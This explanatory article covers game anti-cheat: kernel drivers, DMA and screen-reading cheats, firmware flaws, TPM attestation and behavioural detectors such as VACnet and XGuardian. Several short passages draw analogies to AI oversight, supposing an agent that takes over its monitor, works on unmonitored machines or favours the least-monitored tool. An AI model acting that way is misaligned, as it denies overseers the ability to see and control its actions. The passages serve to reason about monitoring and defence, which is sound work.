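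Crashes are a more common complaint. A fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer. Anti-cheat software can also conflict with other drivers. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported in August that games were crashing on computers with outdated drivers for coloured lighting, because of how those drivers interacted with strict anti-cheat software. Microsoft's solution was to disable the drivers automatically. In September, TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) described reports that a test version of a Windows update was crashing several games that use anti-cheat software. Anti-cheat products can also conflict with each other. Dorner and Klausner note that games protected by Easy Anti-Cheat will not start if BattlEye's driver is running.

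Some products have weakened the computer's other defences. Dorner and Klausner found that FACEIT told players to switch off memory integrity so that its software could monitor certain Windows processes. Riot now requires players to turn memory integrity on if they do not want Vanguard to start with the computer.

The most serious objection is that attackers could use the anti-cheat driver themselves. In August 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used the signed anti-cheat driver of the game Genshin Impact to shut down antivirus software before installing ransomware. The criminals brought the driver with them, so the attack also worked on computers without the game. An earlier flaw, recorded in 2005 in some versions of GameGuard, a Korean anti-cheat product found in many online role-playing games, let any program on the computer act with an administrator's privileges.

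So a flawed anti-cheat driver can become one of the vulnerable drivers that anti-cheat teams work hard to block. The secret club article answers that attackers could compromise any software company, including Microsoft. That is true, but a kernel driver gives them more access if they succeed, and its signature lets them load it even on computers whose owners never installed it. Similarly, an AI agent could learn to manipulate or take over a monitor that has broad access to a company's systems.

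### Microsoft's plans since the CrowdStrike outage

Antivirus companies put drivers in the kernel for much the same reasons as anti-cheat companies. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows devices, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates*. Microsoft met security companies that September to discuss how their products could rely less on the kernel. By mid-2025 it was preparing a limited test of interfaces that would let antivirus software run in user mode, as Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced.

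The new platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that Windows itself now collects information about events such as programs starting and files changing, and passes it to the security product, which can block an action from user mode. If a security product or one of its rules causes problems at startup, Windows has ways to recover.

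Microsoft lists eight products that will adopt the platform between late 2026 and the first half of 2027, none of them from an anti-cheat company. Even among antivirus makers, the move is partial. CrowdStrike says the platform will add to its customers' existing kernel protection, and does not say it will remove its driver.

Microsoft also wants fewer kernel drivers in general. In *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (2026), Microsoft says it is helping manufacturers move drivers to user mode or replace them with Microsoft's own, and will withdraw outdated or low-quality drivers from Windows Update. Windows Central's *Microsoft is raising the bar and making major changes* lists networking, cameras, printers and audio among the areas where Microsoft expects much less kernel code over the coming years. Windows will still support other companies'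 kernel drivers, so anti-cheat companies do not have to move their drivers out of the kernel. They would benefit if manufacturers did so, since fewer kernel drivers should eventually mean fewer vulnerable ones for cheaters to use.

When Microsoft introduced Kernel Patch Protection, some antivirus companies relied on modifying the kernel. McAfee asked Microsoft to drop the protection or make exceptions for trusted companies. Microsoft made no exceptions, but it worked with security companies on new interfaces that let them do some of what they had done by modifying the kernel.

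Interfaces of this kind suit antivirus software better than anti-cheat. Antivirus software tries to keep attackers out of the kernel, while a cheater may deliberately let the cheat in. Moving anti-cheat out of the kernel would therefore reduce crashes but bring back the problem of false answers, unless there were another way to check the kernel's state. Microsoft is working on that separately. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that Microsoft is testing a feature that lets applications such as Battle.net, a game launcher, see how well a computer is protected, and plans a wider release in 2027.

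## Cheating hardware and proof of the computer's state

Scanners and kernel drivers can only examine the computer they run on. As they improved, some cheaters moved the cheat to a second computer, and others switched to programs that work only from the picture on the screen. Game companies responded by relying on security hardware inside the player's computer. This hardware can block some cheats and provide evidence of what software the computer has loaded.

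### Copying memory to a second computer

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write a computer's memory without going through the processor. Sound cards, Wi-Fi adapters and many other ordinary devices use it. A DMA cheat uses a special card installed in the gaming computer to copy memory to a second computer, where the cheat searches it for information such as the other team's positions. To help with aiming, the second computer can also send commands back through a device that imitates a keyboard and mouse, as Tom's Hardware's *Valorant anti-cheat update soft-bricks $6,000 cheating hardware* describes.

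The cheat never runs on the gaming computer, so a scanner has no cheat program or kernel driver to find. The card is still in the computer, but cheat developers disguise it as an ordinary device, such as a network adapter. An anti-cheat system can look for a device that does not behave like the real product. It may also detect the imitation keyboard and mouse, or a player who keeps reacting to opponents behind walls. Owning a card is weak evidence of cheating, because software developers and security researchers also use them for work.

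In January 2025, Koskinas wrote in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that a full DMA setup cost more than $1,000. By mid-2026, Riot was talking about $6,000 devices. Both figures come from Riot and may describe different equipment, so it is unclear how much prices have risen. $6,000 would pay for about two years of the most expensive cheat subscription that Collins and colleagues found.

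### Cheats that only see the screen

A screen-reading cheat, or pixelbot, searches the game's picture for opponents, using either the colour of their outlines or an object-recognition model. It then moves the mouse or fires. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) explains that cheaters adopted this method because it never touches the game's memory, which anti-cheat software monitors.

The simplest pixelbots are scripts that run on the gaming computer, where a scanner can find them. Others run on a second computer that receives a copy of the video signal and returns mouse movements through a small hardware controller. According to *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026), this arrangement also avoids kernel-level monitoring. The gaming computer does nothing unusual except send its video to another machine, and many people who stream their matches do that too.

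A pixelbot gets no hidden information, so fog of war and memory protection do not affect it. It still has to send commands to the game, so one way to detect it is to check the input. Koskinas says Vanguard rejects input from any device other than the player's main one. Cheat developers have found ways around this, which Koskinas does not disclose. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* mentions experimental systems that stimulate the player's muscles electrically. With such a system, the input would come from the player's own hand, and the company would have to recognise the cheat from recorded play.

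These cheats are cheap because free vision models and AI coding tools have reduced the skill needed to make one, and because, according to Koskinas, reading the screen doesn't work well enough to sell for the price of a private DMA cheat. In early 2025 pixelbots were the usual choice in Brazil, while cheaters in North America were moving to DMA hardware. European cheaters had gone back to kernel cheats with stolen or fraudulent certificates. Koskinas does not explain these regional differences, but what people can afford is probably one reason.

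An AI agent might also be able to do part of its work on a computer that its developer does not monitor. The monitor would then see only the information the agent received and the actions it took. This inference suggests that limiting where an agent can send information matters as much as inspecting the machine it runs on.

### Cheats that start before Windows

When a computer is switched on, it first runs its firmware, which is stored on the motherboard. The firmware starts the hardware and then loads Windows. Mohamed, a member of Riot's anti-cheat team, explains that software loaded earlier usually has more privilege and can manipulate whatever loads later. Windows and Vanguard both load near the end of this sequence.

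A bootkit takes advantage of this by changing Windows while it loads from disk. It can turn off both the checks that detect changes to the kernel and the rule that drivers need a valid signature. Koskinas mentions a price of $300 and says many customers leave their own computers unable to start. Customers also give an unknown developer complete control of the machine.

Some cheats run Windows inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by other software. That software can read and change the game's memory from outside. Koskinas says this is extremely difficult to do without the anti-cheat software noticing.

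### What the security hardware does

Secure Boot is a defense against bootkits, which are cheats that start before Windows. The firmware checks the digital signature on the Windows bootloader, the program that starts Windows, before running it. A cheat developer can modify the bootloader but cannot sign the new version, because Microsoft keeps the signing key secret. Valorant requires Secure Boot on Windows 11 and League of Legends does not. Koskinas says bootkits are more popular in League, which is some evidence that the requirement works. But DMA cheats are also less useful in League, which may lead more cheaters there to choose a bootkit.

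The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) controls which parts of memory a device can reach. Without it, a DMA card can request any location in memory. When it is on, the card must use a separate set of addresses, which the IOMMU translates into real locations using a table. Riot can use this to make the game's memory unreadable to the card. *Active Access* (2019) describes how the hardware blocks a forbidden request, logs it and reports it to the operating system.

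The protection has gaps. Many honest players use devices whose drivers do not support it, so Riot cannot apply full restrictions to everyone. Koskinas wrote in June 2026 that Riot had spent the past year applying full restrictions to high-ranked Valorant cheaters who used DMA. *DICE* (2020) cites earlier research showing that some DMA attacks still work with the IOMMU on.

Virtualisation-based security (VBS) isolates a set of protections, including memory integrity, from the ordinary kernel. A cheat driver running in that kernel should therefore be unable to switch off the checks on kernel code.

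The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that keeps keys and records separate from the computer's main processor and memory. Even software in the kernel cannot read its secret keys. It also contains a key set at the factory, which Riot can use to recognise a banned computer. MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* points out that the TPM only provides its stored information and leaves any action to other software, so the TPM does not block cheats itself.

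Xbox Wire's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025) says that none of these features can stop cheating if the player turns them off. The company therefore needs a reliable way to tell whether they are on.

### The December 2025 firmware flaw

In 2025 Riot's researchers found that the firmware on some computers reported that one of these protections was on when it was off. The protection was meant to cover the first seconds after the computer starts, before Windows's own defenses are running, when the firmware has to set up the IOMMU so that a card cannot freely read or change memory.

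On the affected motherboards, the firmware reported to Windows that this protection was active but had not set up the IOMMU correctly. A player who checked the firmware settings would have seen the protection switched on. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, confirmed the flaw independently of Riot in *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025). It says a DMA card could alter memory and insert code before Windows' protections loaded. The code could then hide before Vanguard started.

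CERT/CC credits Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot with finding the flaw. It lists ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI as affected and says they were notified on August 14, 2025. Processor makers, firmware suppliers and computer manufacturers were notified in October, and the flaw became public on December 17.

The problem affected several generations of hardware. ASUS listed affected motherboards for 13 series of Intel chipsets, and Gigabyte's fixes covered boards for both Intel and AMD processors. CERT/CC listed AMD, Intel and three firmware suppliers as unaffected. Five days after publication, it still listed the status of more than a dozen other companies, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, as unknown.

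All four affected manufacturers issued firmware updates. ASUS customers also had to choose full protection in the firmware settings after installing the update.

Gigabyte rated the flaw as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, taking into account that an attacker needs physical access to the computer. That makes sense for an office computer that strangers cannot touch, but a cheater owns the computer and can put any card in it. A flaw with a medium rating can therefore be serious for a game company.

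Riot began preventing some players from launching Valorant until they updated their firmware or turned on the missing protections. It applied these restrictions to accounts or computers with suspicious hardware behaviour or unusual statistics. Mohamed says Riot may restrict a player it does not suspect of cheating because the computer's configuration is too similar to those of cheaters who avoid detection. Riot was also considering extending the requirement to everyone in Valorant's highest ranks.

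Mohamed writes that if the flaw had gone unnoticed, it would have nullified every existing defence against DMA cheats. That claim is plausible for defences that start with Windows or later, since a cheat could already be hidden by then. It seems too strong for detection from recorded play, which does not depend on the player's computer. Mohamed gives no figure for how many cheaters used the flaw.

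### Checking that a safeguard works

Windows had relied on the firmware's own report that the protection was active. A monitor that relied on the same report would have been wrong too, however often it checked. Testing whether the protection blocks a forbidden memory request would give better evidence. Chamberlain tested Valorant's fog of war in a similar way, by writing wallhacks to see what they could still find.

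Independent checks are difficult at this level. *TPMSpy* (2026) says that most software involved in starting a computer lacks a precise description of how it uses the TPM, and that this use is hard to observe directly. It lists Windows among the systems whose developers rarely publish these details, while the developers of systemd, a set of basic programs for Linux, do document them. The paper looks for ways to reconstruct the evidence independently.

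The same problem could arise with an AI agent. Suppose a company runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and the status page lists internet access as blocked. The page may only show that somebody selected that setting. Trying a harmless connection from inside the sandbox would give better evidence, and the company should repeat the test after each update. Even then, the test would cover only the route the company tried.

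### The dispute over disabled hardware

In May 2026 an update to Vanguard stopped many DMA cards from working. Riot celebrated with a photograph of a pile of cheating devices and jokingly congratulated the owners on their new paperweights. Windows Central's *Congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight* (2026) reports that many people took this to mean that Riot was permanently disabling cheaters' computers. Users said that even after they removed Vanguard, the cards stayed unusable until they reinstalled Windows. Notebookcheck's *Riot remotely disables users' hardware with new Vanguard update* describes the update similarly.

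Riot answered on May 22 that Vanguard "does not damage hardware or disable your devices". *Riot Games Denies Using Anti-Cheat Software That Bricks Hackers' Computers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the photograph showed equipment sold specifically for cheating in Valorant. Riot said it had made those devices worthless for the game without harming PCs, their components or their software. The update used the IOMMU to stop the cards from working. Owners could use the cards again by turning the IOMMU off, but they could not then play Riot's games.

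Riot's statement may have added to the alarm by warning that continuing to cheat after detection could lead to hardware failures or instability, as reported in Mein-MMO's *Riot comments on the allegations that its anti-cheat could damage PCs*. This need not mean physical damage. An IOMMU doesn't damage hardware when it refuses a memory request, but the computer may crash if the card or its driver cannot handle the refusal.

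The public evidence mostly supports Riot's account. Tom's Hardware mentions users' reports that everything worked normally again after they reinstalled the operating system, which would not have happened if the update had destroyed their devices. Mein-MMO could not confirm any claims of permanent damage. But the reports suggest that the block could last after the game closed, and perhaps after Vanguard was removed. A lasting change to a Windows setting would explain this, although Riot does not mention one in its statement.

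Riot's assurance that the update affected only people trying to use cheating devices is also hard to verify. Some players who said they had not cheated complained of problems with Vanguard, though a few may have been lying and others may have had unrelated faults. Riot does not reveal how it identifies the cards, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it makes a mistake.

### How Windows records drivers

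Vanguard can start with the computer or run in what Riot calls on-demand mode. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* (2026) dates on-demand mode to June 24. In this mode, Vanguard's driver loads when the player opens a Riot game and unloads when the player closes it. Windows records which other drivers load while Vanguard's driver is unloaded.

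The record is an example of attestation, which is evidence from the computer's hardware that lets someone else check what software has loaded. Microsoft had already announced a form of it for Windows in *Introducing Windows Defender System Guard runtime attestation* (2018). Vanguard needed a complete list of drivers, including any that had already unloaded.

Windows keeps the list in an ordinary log and uses the TPM to make changes to the log detectable. The TPM has small stores called registers, each holding a single value. Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices* gives the rule for updating one:

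new value = hash(old value + hash of driver)

The plus sign means that the computer joins the two pieces of data end to end. The hash is the same kind of fingerprint that anti-cheat software uses to check game files. Suppose the register starts at R0 and three drivers load:

1. A keyboard driver, A, loads. The register becomes R1 = hash(R0 + hash of A).
2. A vulnerable driver, B, loads and lets a cheat into the kernel. The register becomes R2 = hash(R1 + hash of B).
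3. A sound driver, C, loads. The register becomes R3 = hash(R2 + hash of C).

The cheater now unloads B and deletes it from the log, leaving A and C. Anyone checking the log starts at R0 and repeats the calculation for the drivers listed. The result is hash(R1 + hash of C), which does not match R3. Reordering the drivers in the log would also cause a mismatch.

The same effect appears with a simpler rule that multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the driver's number and keeps the last two digits. If the register starts at 0 and drivers 12, 45 and 30 load in that order, its value goes to 12, then 29, then 33. Without driver 45, it would go from 12 to 14, so leaving out that driver changes the final value even though another driver loads after it.

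With such a simple rule, a cheater could change the last driver's number to 49 and get back to 33. A real hash makes it impractical to find a replacement that gives the right answer. In *Platform Configuration Registers*, Arthur and Challener say this is why nobody can remove a measurement from the record. The cheater cannot write R3 or some other value into the register either, because software can only add to it. Resetting the TPM clears the register, but that requires restarting the computer, which also removes the loaded drivers from memory.

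### What the game company receives

The game company still needs to know that the record comes from a real TPM and describes the computer as it is now. Microsoft's *GetRuntimeAttestationReport* describes how a program obtains a signed report:

1. The program supplies a 32-byte number that is different each time.
2. The Secure Kernel, the isolated part of Windows that VBS protects, produces a report containing that number, the list of loaded drivers and information about the checks on kernel code. It signs the report.
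3. The company's server checks the signature and the contents. The number prevents a cheater from sending an old report from before the cheat loaded.

The program can request new reports during play. The report is valid only if the TPM, Secure Boot, VBS, memory integrity and the IOMMU are all on. Windows must also not be in a testing or debugging mode.

Even a user-mode program can request this report, which largely solves the problem of a compromised kernel giving false answers. A cheat in the ordinary kernel might block the report, but it should not be able to forge the signature, and a missing report is a reason to refuse to start the game.

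Koskinas says the driver record contains only names and hashes, so Riot does not need personal information from the player. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes hardware attestation as an alternative to kernel-level anti-cheat on Linux. Riot uses hardware attestation on Windows to avoid running its driver all the time, but the driver still runs during play.

### What the driver record does not prove

The record shows which drivers loaded, but not whether they are safe, because a vulnerable driver can also have a valid hash. In November 2026 the public catalogue LOLDrivers had 713 entries for vulnerable or malicious Windows drivers. According to the catalogue, some known risky drivers can still load with memory integrity on. Riot can compare the record with lists like this, but new flaws keep appearing. *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and Oliveri, 2025) identified drivers not previously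 known to be vulnerable, including an old one signed by Microsoft that could turn off Windows' checks on kernel code.

If researchers discover next month that a driver is vulnerable, the record will show which computers had loaded it, but not whether anyone exploited the flaw. Honest players use these drivers too, so having loaded one is weak grounds for a ban.

A cheat may also work without a driver. A pixelbot on a second computer adds nothing to the record of drivers, and neither does a DMA card that works without a driver of its own. The IOMMU may block the card, but the record can't show that it did.

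Finally, the company has to trust the parts of the computer that produce the evidence. Jagt's *Analysis of Windows Secure Kernel security bugs* describes a previously unknown flaw in the Secure Kernel, which signs the report. The December firmware flaw is a different kind of problem, because the TPM could have recorded the faulty firmware accurately without revealing that the IOMMU was off. Until Riot found the flaw, that firmware's hash would have looked normal.

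Developers could use the same kind of record for an AI agent's actions, so that nobody could later delete an entry without causing a mismatch. This would be useful if the agent had permission to edit its own logs. It would not help with actions that were never logged, or with harmful actions that were logged accurately but in terms that looked routine.

### How many players qualify

Koskinas reports that 34.33% of players had computers that met all the requirements in June 2026, and that this share was growing by one or two percentage points a month. About 3% had hardware that could not meet them. The remaining players would have to upgrade Windows or change settings, including some in the firmware menus that Vanguard cannot change for them.

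At that rate, everyone with suitable hardware would qualify in between two and a half and just over five years. Koskinas expects growth to level off before then. Tom's Hardware notes that many players leave VBS and memory integrity off because of the slowdown, and that turning them on can stop older devices from working.

On-demand mode is optional, and players who do nothing keep the old version of Vanguard. Koskinas describes the mode partly as a way to separate players by how much Riot can trust their computers. Every player who qualifies lets Riot spend more effort on the rest.

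But failing to qualify is very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose 1% of players cheat and none of the cheaters has the protections on. If 35% of all players qualify, only about 1.5% of the rest are cheaters. It is reasonable for Riot to examine that group more closely, but not to ban people for being in it.

### Cheaters move to the weakest permitted system

Koskinas argues that cheaters deliberately go back to older versions of Windows. Over 90 days, Riot detected cheating by a larger share of the players on those versions. Windows 10 lacks some of the functions that Vanguard uses to examine how drivers communicate, and flaws discovered since Microsoft ended regular support make it easier to reach the game's memory.

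The comparison only includes cheaters whom Riot caught. If cheats on newer versions are harder to detect, the real difference is smaller. The explanation still makes sense, because older versions give a cheater more weaknesses to exploit. Microsoft's stricter rules on old driver signatures apply only to Windows 11 version 24H2 and later and to a recent server version, so a player on Windows 10 does not get that protection.

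People also exploit gaps in rules outside the computer. In early 2025 Koskinas reported that some players in China were using virtual private networks to reach servers elsewhere in Asia, where Chinese identity requirements did not apply. In Turkey, many internet cafés had cheats already installed on their computers. Riot had exempted cafés from its bans on individual computers because many people use each machine, and cheaters benefited. Riot began withdrawing the exemption from cafés that repeatedly had problems.

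An AI agent that can choose between several tools or machines might also use the least monitored one, either deliberately or because fewer of its actions fail there. If so, improving monitoring on the main system would achieve little while an older system still let the agent do the same things.

Games could close these gaps by requiring the newest protections from everyone, but that would shut out many honest players. Riot requires at least Windows 11 version 25H2, released in 2025, for on-demand mode, but still lets people play on older versions. Koskinas says any further requirements will mainly apply to players in the most competitive groups, at the highest ranks or on unusual devices.

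## Detecting cheats from recorded play

Behavioural detection means inferring cheating from recorded play, without inspecting the player's computer. A pixelbot on a second computer leaves nothing for a scanner to find, but the server still receives its aiming movements. Behavioural detection also works the same way on every version of Windows, so a cheater can't avoid it by going back to an older one.

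### From recorded play to a verdict

Many shooters save each match as a replay file, which records what every player did and lets people watch the match again later. For catching aimbots, the most useful data in the file are two angles. Pitch describes how far up or down the player is looking, and yaw describes the direction to the left or right. A typical detector goes from these angles to a verdict in five steps:

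1. The detector picks out the moments that matter. Players spend most of a match away from any fighting, so it keeps only a second or two around each shot or kill.
2. It calculates features, which are numbers that summarise the movement, such as the speed of the player's aim and how sharply the aim changes direction.
3. A classifier, usually a model trained on examples of cheating and honest play, turns the features into a score.
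4. The company chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every player whose score exceeds it.
5. A reviewer watches the flagged play and decides whether the player cheated. Some systems skip this step and act on the score alone.

Suppose an opponent is 30 degrees to the player's right and the server records the player's aim 64 times a second. A crude aimbot might turn the full 30 degrees between one record and the next, then stop abruptly. A person would take perhaps a fifth of a second, or about 13 records, speeding up, slowing down and often correcting a small overshoot. The two may hit equally often, but their turning speeds look very different.

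A wallhack does not move the player's aim, but it can affect where the player chooses to aim. *XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) describes a cheater who used only a wallhack. Honest players look around and react when an opponent appears. This cheater was already aiming at the right spot and waited for the opponent to walk into it, so the suspicious sign was too little movement.

### What the cheater can and cannot control

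The detector runs on the game company's servers, where the cheater cannot read its code, switch it off or give it false scan results. Cheat developers can reverse-engineer a kernel driver to see what it detects, but they mostly have to work out what a server-side detector catches from the bans their customers receive.

The company also doesn't need a copy of the cheat. AI-written aimbots may each need a separate signature, but many will probably move the mouse in similarly unnatural ways.

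However, the cheater controls what the detector sees, as an AI agent would if its monitor read only its actions. A player can slow the aimbot down, use it only in important fights or switch it off once the team is ahead. The company can make evasion harder by choosing data that the cheater cannot easily dilute. Zhang and colleagues examine kills rather than shots because a cheater can fill the record with harmless shots by firing at random, but needs kills to win.

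### VACnet and Overwatch

Valve has explained its detector, VACnet, in unusual detail. In 2016 the programmer John McDonald noticed that players of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO) seemed to talk only about cheating. Valve spent about a year building VACnet, and McDonald presented it at the Game Developers Conference in 2018, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*.

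CS:GO already had a system called Overwatch, in which players acted as jurors. When players reported somebody for cheating, the jurors watched a replay and decided whether to convict. VACnet became a second source of cases for them.

Valve started with aimbots because they act at an easily defined moment, when the player fires. For each shot, VACnet used the changes in pitch and yaw from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result, such as a miss or a headshot. One shot is weak evidence, so the model examined 140 shots from a stretch of eight rounds and estimated how likely a juror would be to convict the player who fired them.

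Players were completing about 600,000 ten-player matches a day, and checking everyone in a match took about four minutes of processor time. That makes 2.4 million minutes a day, enough to keep about 1,700 processors busy around the clock. Valve bought twice that many to leave room for growth.

When a player submitted the case, the jurors convicted only 15% to 30% of the time. McDonald said the rate depended on things like whether the game was on sale and whether it was spring break. When VACnet submitted the case, they convicted 80% to 95% of the time. VACnet's cases did not begin to produce more convictions than acquittals until early December 2017.

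Valve kept accepting players' reports and regularly retrained VACnet on the jurors' verdicts. Players could notice a new kind of cheating that VACnet did not yet recognise, and once jurors had convicted some of those cheaters, VACnet could learn from the cases. If Valve had trained VACnet only on the cases VACnet referred, it would have had little chance to learn about the cheats it was missing.

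Just after Valve retrained VACnet on a new cheat, the conviction rate could be close to 100%, until cheaters adapted. When Valve added VACnet to a two-against-two mode without announcing it, jurors convicted in 99% of its cases there for a while. Part of VACnet's success therefore came from surprise, and a company that measures a new detector in its first weeks will probably overestimate how well it will work later.

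### What a conviction rate measures

The 80% to 95% conviction rate shows that most of the cases VACnet sent to jurors were good, but not what share of cheaters it caught. Suppose 10,000 players are cheating and a detector refers only the 100 most obvious ones. If the jurors convict 95 of them, the conviction rate is 95%, but the detector has caught less than 1% of the cheaters. McDonald said that subtle cheats remained difficult.

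Players' reports can be useful even when their conviction rate is low. If players submit 1,000 cases and the jurors convict 200, those reports catch more cheaters than a detector that submits 100 cases and gets 90 convictions, though they take up much more of the jurors' time.

The jurors could also be wrong. VACnet learned to predict their verdicts, so whenever a careful cheater fooled them, it learned to classify that way of playing as innocent. A more powerful model would only predict the same mistaken verdicts more accurately.

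### The base-rate problem

Cheaters are a small minority in most games, so even an accurate detector can flag more honest players than cheaters. The share of flagged players who really are cheaters is called the precision:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, the share of all players who cheat. The detection rate t is the share of cheaters the detector flags, and the false positive rate f is the share of honest players it flags.

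If 1% of a million players cheat, a detector that flags 90% of cheaters and 1% of honest players will flag 9,000 of the 10,000 cheaters and 9,900 of the 990,000 honest players. Its precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 47.6%, so a company that banned everyone flagged would ban more honest players than cheaters.

If the false positive rate were 0.01%, the detector would flag only 99 honest players, and the precision would be 98.9%. Catching every cheater at the original false positive rate would help far less, raising the precision only to 50.3%. The table shows the precision for other combinations, all with a detection rate of 90%.

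| Share of players who cheat | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 78.9% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |

Nobody knows the true base rate of cheating. WIN.gg's *this csgo player just proved how bad cheating problem really is* gives a figure for one CS:GO player: 3.8% of the 23,000 accounts the player had met later received a ban for cheating. The figure is rough because it comes from one person's sample and includes only cheaters Valve caught.

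Riot gives a much lower figure for its own games, about 0.7% of ranked matches. If each of those matches had one cheater among ten players, about 0.07% of the players in an average match would be cheating. The detector in the example would then have a precision of only about 6%. When a company's other defences work well, behavioural detection becomes less precise, because there are fewer cheaters to find but just as many honest players to flag by mistake.

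A low false positive rate per match can add up to a much higher rate per player. At 0.01% per match, someone who plays 300 matches a year would have about a 3% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, though. Most honest players might never trigger the detector, while a few with an unusual style trigger it repeatedly. Waiting for several flags before acting would help the first group much more than the second.

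A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose reviewers look at all 18,900 flagged players in the example, confirm 90% of the cheaters and clear 95% of the honest players. They would convict 8,100 cheaters and 495 honest players, so precision would be about 94%. This assumes that the reviewers and the detector make different mistakes. If the software flags an honest player for inhuman-looking aim, a reviewer may make the same mistake.

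### Testing detectors on known cheaters

To measure detection and false positive rates, researchers need to know which players cheated, and one way to know is to recruit the players themselves. In *BotScreen* (2023), Choi, Ko and Cha recruited 14 members of a gaming clan, ranging from average players to professionals. The players generated 7.8 million frames of data by playing CS:GO with and without an aimbot. The labels were reliable because the researchers knew exactly when somebody was cheating. Their detector reached an accuracy of 97.64%.

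BotScreen was trained only on honest play and flagged aiming that differed from it, so in principle it could recognise an aimbot nobody had seen before. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the test used only one aimbot, and 14 people cannot represent the range of honest playing styles in a game with millions of players.

Unlike VACnet, BotScreen runs on the players' computers, because Choi and colleagues wanted to avoid the server costs that Valve had faced. Each client examines the opponents its own player can see and reports suspicious aiming to the server, so no cheater's computer has to report on its own user. The detector runs in an enclave, the same kind of protected memory that BlackMirror used against wallhacks, so it also relies on the processor. According to Zhang and colleagues, the enclave technology was deprecated in 2021, which makes BotScreen hard to adopt widely.

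XGuardian, Zhang and colleagues' detector, uses data from real cheaters instead. 5EPlay, a competitive platform for Counter-Strike 2, supplied recordings of about 2,900 matches with 5,486 players, 350 of whom it had identified as cheaters. Its anti-cheat system did the first filtering, and people then checked the labels. These data are much more realistic than BotScreen's, but the labels are less certain because undetected cheaters are labelled as honest players.

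XGuardian examines about a second and a half around each kill. It calculates the speed, acceleration and changes of direction of the player's aim, and a neural network scores short overlapping pieces of the movement. A second model combines the results from all of the player's kills in the match. Without data on the time within the match, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.1%. Zhang and colleagues explain that some cheaters switch their cheats on only after falling behind.

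The paper reports that XGuardian has a detection rate of up to 90.7% and a false positive rate of 4.1%. Both figures are averages over cheaters and honest players, weighted by the size of each group. Honest players make up more than nine-tenths of the data, so the averages mostly describe them rather than cheaters. In every row of results, the reported detection rate equals the accuracy, and the reported false positive rate equals one minus the average precision.

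XGuardian's results look worse when recalculated from the paper's tables using the usual definitions. The main test had 127 cheaters and 1,754 honest players. XGuardian caught about 96 of the cheaters, or 76%, but also flagged about 178 honest players, or 10%. Only about 35% of the players it flagged were cheaters. It classified 88.9% of all players correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would have classified about 93% correctly.

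Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with six arrangements of the data. By the same recalculation, XGuardian caught 75% to 93% of cheaters in five of them and about 30% in the sixth. It also flagged 8% to 13% of honest players.

At its busiest, 5EPlay hosts 150,000 matches a day. With ten players in each, a 10% false positive rate would mean nearly 150,000 false flags a day. The real number might be lower, because the first filtering may have left a sample of honest players who look more suspicious than usual. Even so, a platform could not ban players on this evidence alone.

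Zhang and colleagues want XGuardian to help reviewers by showing which moments look suspicious and why. They tested this with four people who used to review cases for Overwatch. Each judged three pairs of similar cases, with XGuardian's explanation for one case in each pair. Reviewers were faster with the explanation in 11 of the 12 comparisons. One case was an honest player whom XGuardian had wrongly flagged. All four reviewers correctly cleared this player, though two were not very confident. That is encouraging, but four reviewers are too few to show how often people would accept the software's mistakes.

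The team also tested XGuardian on recordings from two other games. Its accuracy was 84.1% on CS:GO and 81.6% on Farlight84, a mobile shooter with a different style of play. It is unclear from the main text whether the team trained a new model for each game. If it did, the results show that the method can be retrained for other games, but not that a trained detector would work on a game it wasn't trained on.

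*Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues, July 2026) shows the trade-off between catching cheaters and sparing honest players more directly. It describes YAACS, a detector for aimbots in CS:GO that uses features such as movement and grenade use as well as aim, on the theory that people with an aimbot neglect the rest of the game. The paper compares a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads events in order, with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests.

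The decision tree was 96.2% accurate and the LSTM 88.6%, but the tree wrongly flagged 2.68% of honest cases and the LSTM only 0.97%. The LSTM's lower accuracy therefore implies that it missed more cheaters. Dhinge and colleagues prefer the LSTM because they care most about avoiding false accusations. If these rates applied to individual players, and 1% of a million players cheated, the tree would flag about 26,500 honest players and the LSTM about 9,600.

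Even the LSTM's false positive rate is almost a hundred times higher than the 0.01% in the earlier example. A rate that low is also hard to measure. XGuardian's data included 5,136 honest players, the largest count given here for any of these studies. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag an average of about 0.5 players in a group that size. If a detector flagged none of them, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.06%. A game company has far more recordings, but it would still have to establish which players were honest.

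### Blatant and restrained cheating

Players call the most blatant cheaters rage hackers. Some spin continuously and kill opponents with instant headshots. No honest player does this, so the company can set a very strict threshold and still catch them.

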